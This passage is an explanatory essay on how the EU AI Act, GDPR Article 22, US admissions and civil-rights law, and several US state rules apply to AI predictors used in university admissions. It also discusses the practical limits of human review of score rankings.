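The data duty matters most for selection. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". It also requires the data to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. For an admissions predictor those people are applicants, but records of enrolled students leave out everyone the university turned away. A regulator could reasonably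 ask how the university dealt with that gap. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so the university might point to an admissions lottery, a study of applicants near the cut-off or merely a statistical assumption.

According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, test data must provide an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market or into use. A random split of old records could satisfy that definition, even if the test students all entered in the same years as the training students.

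Under the Act, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must declare that level and the metrics used. The provider of a system like GRADE could declare its accuracy without adding that rejecting every applicant would have been almost as accurate.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and disregard its output. The system must log its operation automatically, and the university must normally keep those logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a complaint but too short to validate a prediction of graduation, because a university that deleted the scores after six months could not compare them with who graduated.

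The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a predictor on each new cohort would count as such a change.

The amendment also lets users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A European university that can obtain the data lawfully could therefore check whether its predictor wrongly rejects applicants from some ethnic groups more often.

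Providers assess their own admissions predictors before launch, without needing approval from an outside body. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems may need an external assessment. Technical standards could define "appropriate" accuracy more precisely, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by the European Parliament's research service.

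### When a score all but settles the outcome

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A university rejection would probably have such an effect, while a phone call from an adviser normally would not.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for admissions, because applicants who need a place can hardly refuse. Where the university relies on consent or a contract, applicants can ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

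Article 22 may apply even if an admissions officer signs every rejection. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, neither company might have to explain the score, since SCHUFA would not be making a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

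The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells admissions scores. If a university rejected almost everyone below a certain score, the company's scoring could count as the decision, even if a person signed each rejection. The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", and its ruling concerned credit, so national courts would have to decide how far it extends to admissions.

In February 2025, the Court added in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. Providing only a formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, separately from the AI Act amendment, so universities should check its current text.

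### Race and automated decisions in the United States

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The ruling covers public universities and private ones that receive federal money. It almost certainly rules out both using race as an input to an admissions predictor and setting the separate thresholds for each race that Kleinberg and colleagues considered. It does not prohibit measuring a predictor's errors by race. The law is less settled on methods that use race only during training.

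Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they connect it to her character or abilities as an individual. A model that had learned to raise or lower scores whenever an essay mentions race would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

The rules on unintended discriminatory effects have weakened. Federal civil-rights regulations could require a university to show that its predictor served a real educational need if using it led the university to reject a much larger share of Black applicants than of other applicants. This gave universities a reason to collect validation evidence, although since 2001 only the government, not rejected applicants, has been able to enforce the regulations. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own version of the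 regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, but the order makes federal enforcement of them unlikely.

The Justice Department also warned in July 2025 that neutral criteria can be unlawful if an institution chooses them as a substitute for race. If a university has two equally accurate predictors and picks the one that would lead it to admit more Black applicants, it might now be investigated, even though the older approach to unintended effects would encourage that choice.

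Some states regulate automated decisions directly:

- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 covering AI that is a substantial factor in decisions about education enrolment or opportunities. It called for impact assessments and, where feasible, appeals to a person. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a presidential order of December 2025 criticised it. Universities there need to check which version now applies.
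- **California** adopted rules in 2025 covering admission, suspension and expulsion, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027 for systems already in use. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, which leaves out public and most non-profit universities. They also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.
- **Virginia's** privacy law lets people opt out of profiling for significant decisions, including education enrolment, but exempts universities.

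### The rules and the statistics

The table compares the laws with three questions that earlier sections suggest asking about any admissions predictor.

| Law | Do-nothing baseline? | Later cohort? | Rejected applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No, but the test data must be independent | Arguably, because the data must be representative |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No |
| US ruling on race | No | No | No |
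| Colorado's 2024 law | No, the university chooses the measures | No | No |
| California's rules | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

California's rules test whether a predictor works in only one place, the exception to letting applicants opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the course and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules don't define "works" as doing better than a simple alternative, though a regulator could read it that way.

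The Standards are stricter about evidence. They call for anyone who corrects a correlation for range restriction to publish the uncorrected figure too, so that readers can see how much of a predictor's apparent strength comes from the correction.

### Why rankings are hard to review

Human review is easiest when each case can be decided on its own. A judge can release one defendant without detaining another, but a university with a fixed number of places must reject someone for each extra applicant it admits. Bail judges are therefore a poor guide to how often admissions officials would override a model, although Nielsen and colleagues used them for their estimate.

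Suppose 500 people apply for 200 places and a predictor ranks them. A reviewer reads the file of the applicant ranked 201st and concludes that she would probably graduate. The same may be true of most rejected applicants, so the reviewer has to show that she is a better choice than someone who would otherwise get in, which means reading that person's file too.

Corrections cause a similar problem. If an applicant proves that the university recorded her grades wrongly, the correct grades might move her from 215th to 195th place and push the person in 200th place down to 201st. If he already has an offer and the university has kept no places in reserve, it must exceed its limit, withdraw his offer or reject her despite the correction. An explanation such as "You would have got in with a grade average of 3.2" is also true only if everyone else's scores and the number of places stay the same.

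Having people decide only the cases near the cut-off would save time but leave most rejections to the score. The university could, for example, admit the top 150 by score and have a committee fill the last 50 places from the next 100 applicants. At 20 minutes a file, that would take about 33 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 500 files. The score alone would reject the remaining 250 applicants, five-sixths of all those turned away. After SCHUFA, the university could hardly describe those 250 rejections as human decisions.

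Even near the cut-off, reviewers may just follow the score, as critics of GRADE feared. The university could test this by having two committees, one with the scores and one without, each choose 50 of the same 100 applicants. A committee choosing independently of the ranking would pick about 25 of the predictor's top 50. If the committee with the scores picked 48 of them and the other picked 32, the reviewers who saw the scores would mostly be repeating the predictor's ranking.
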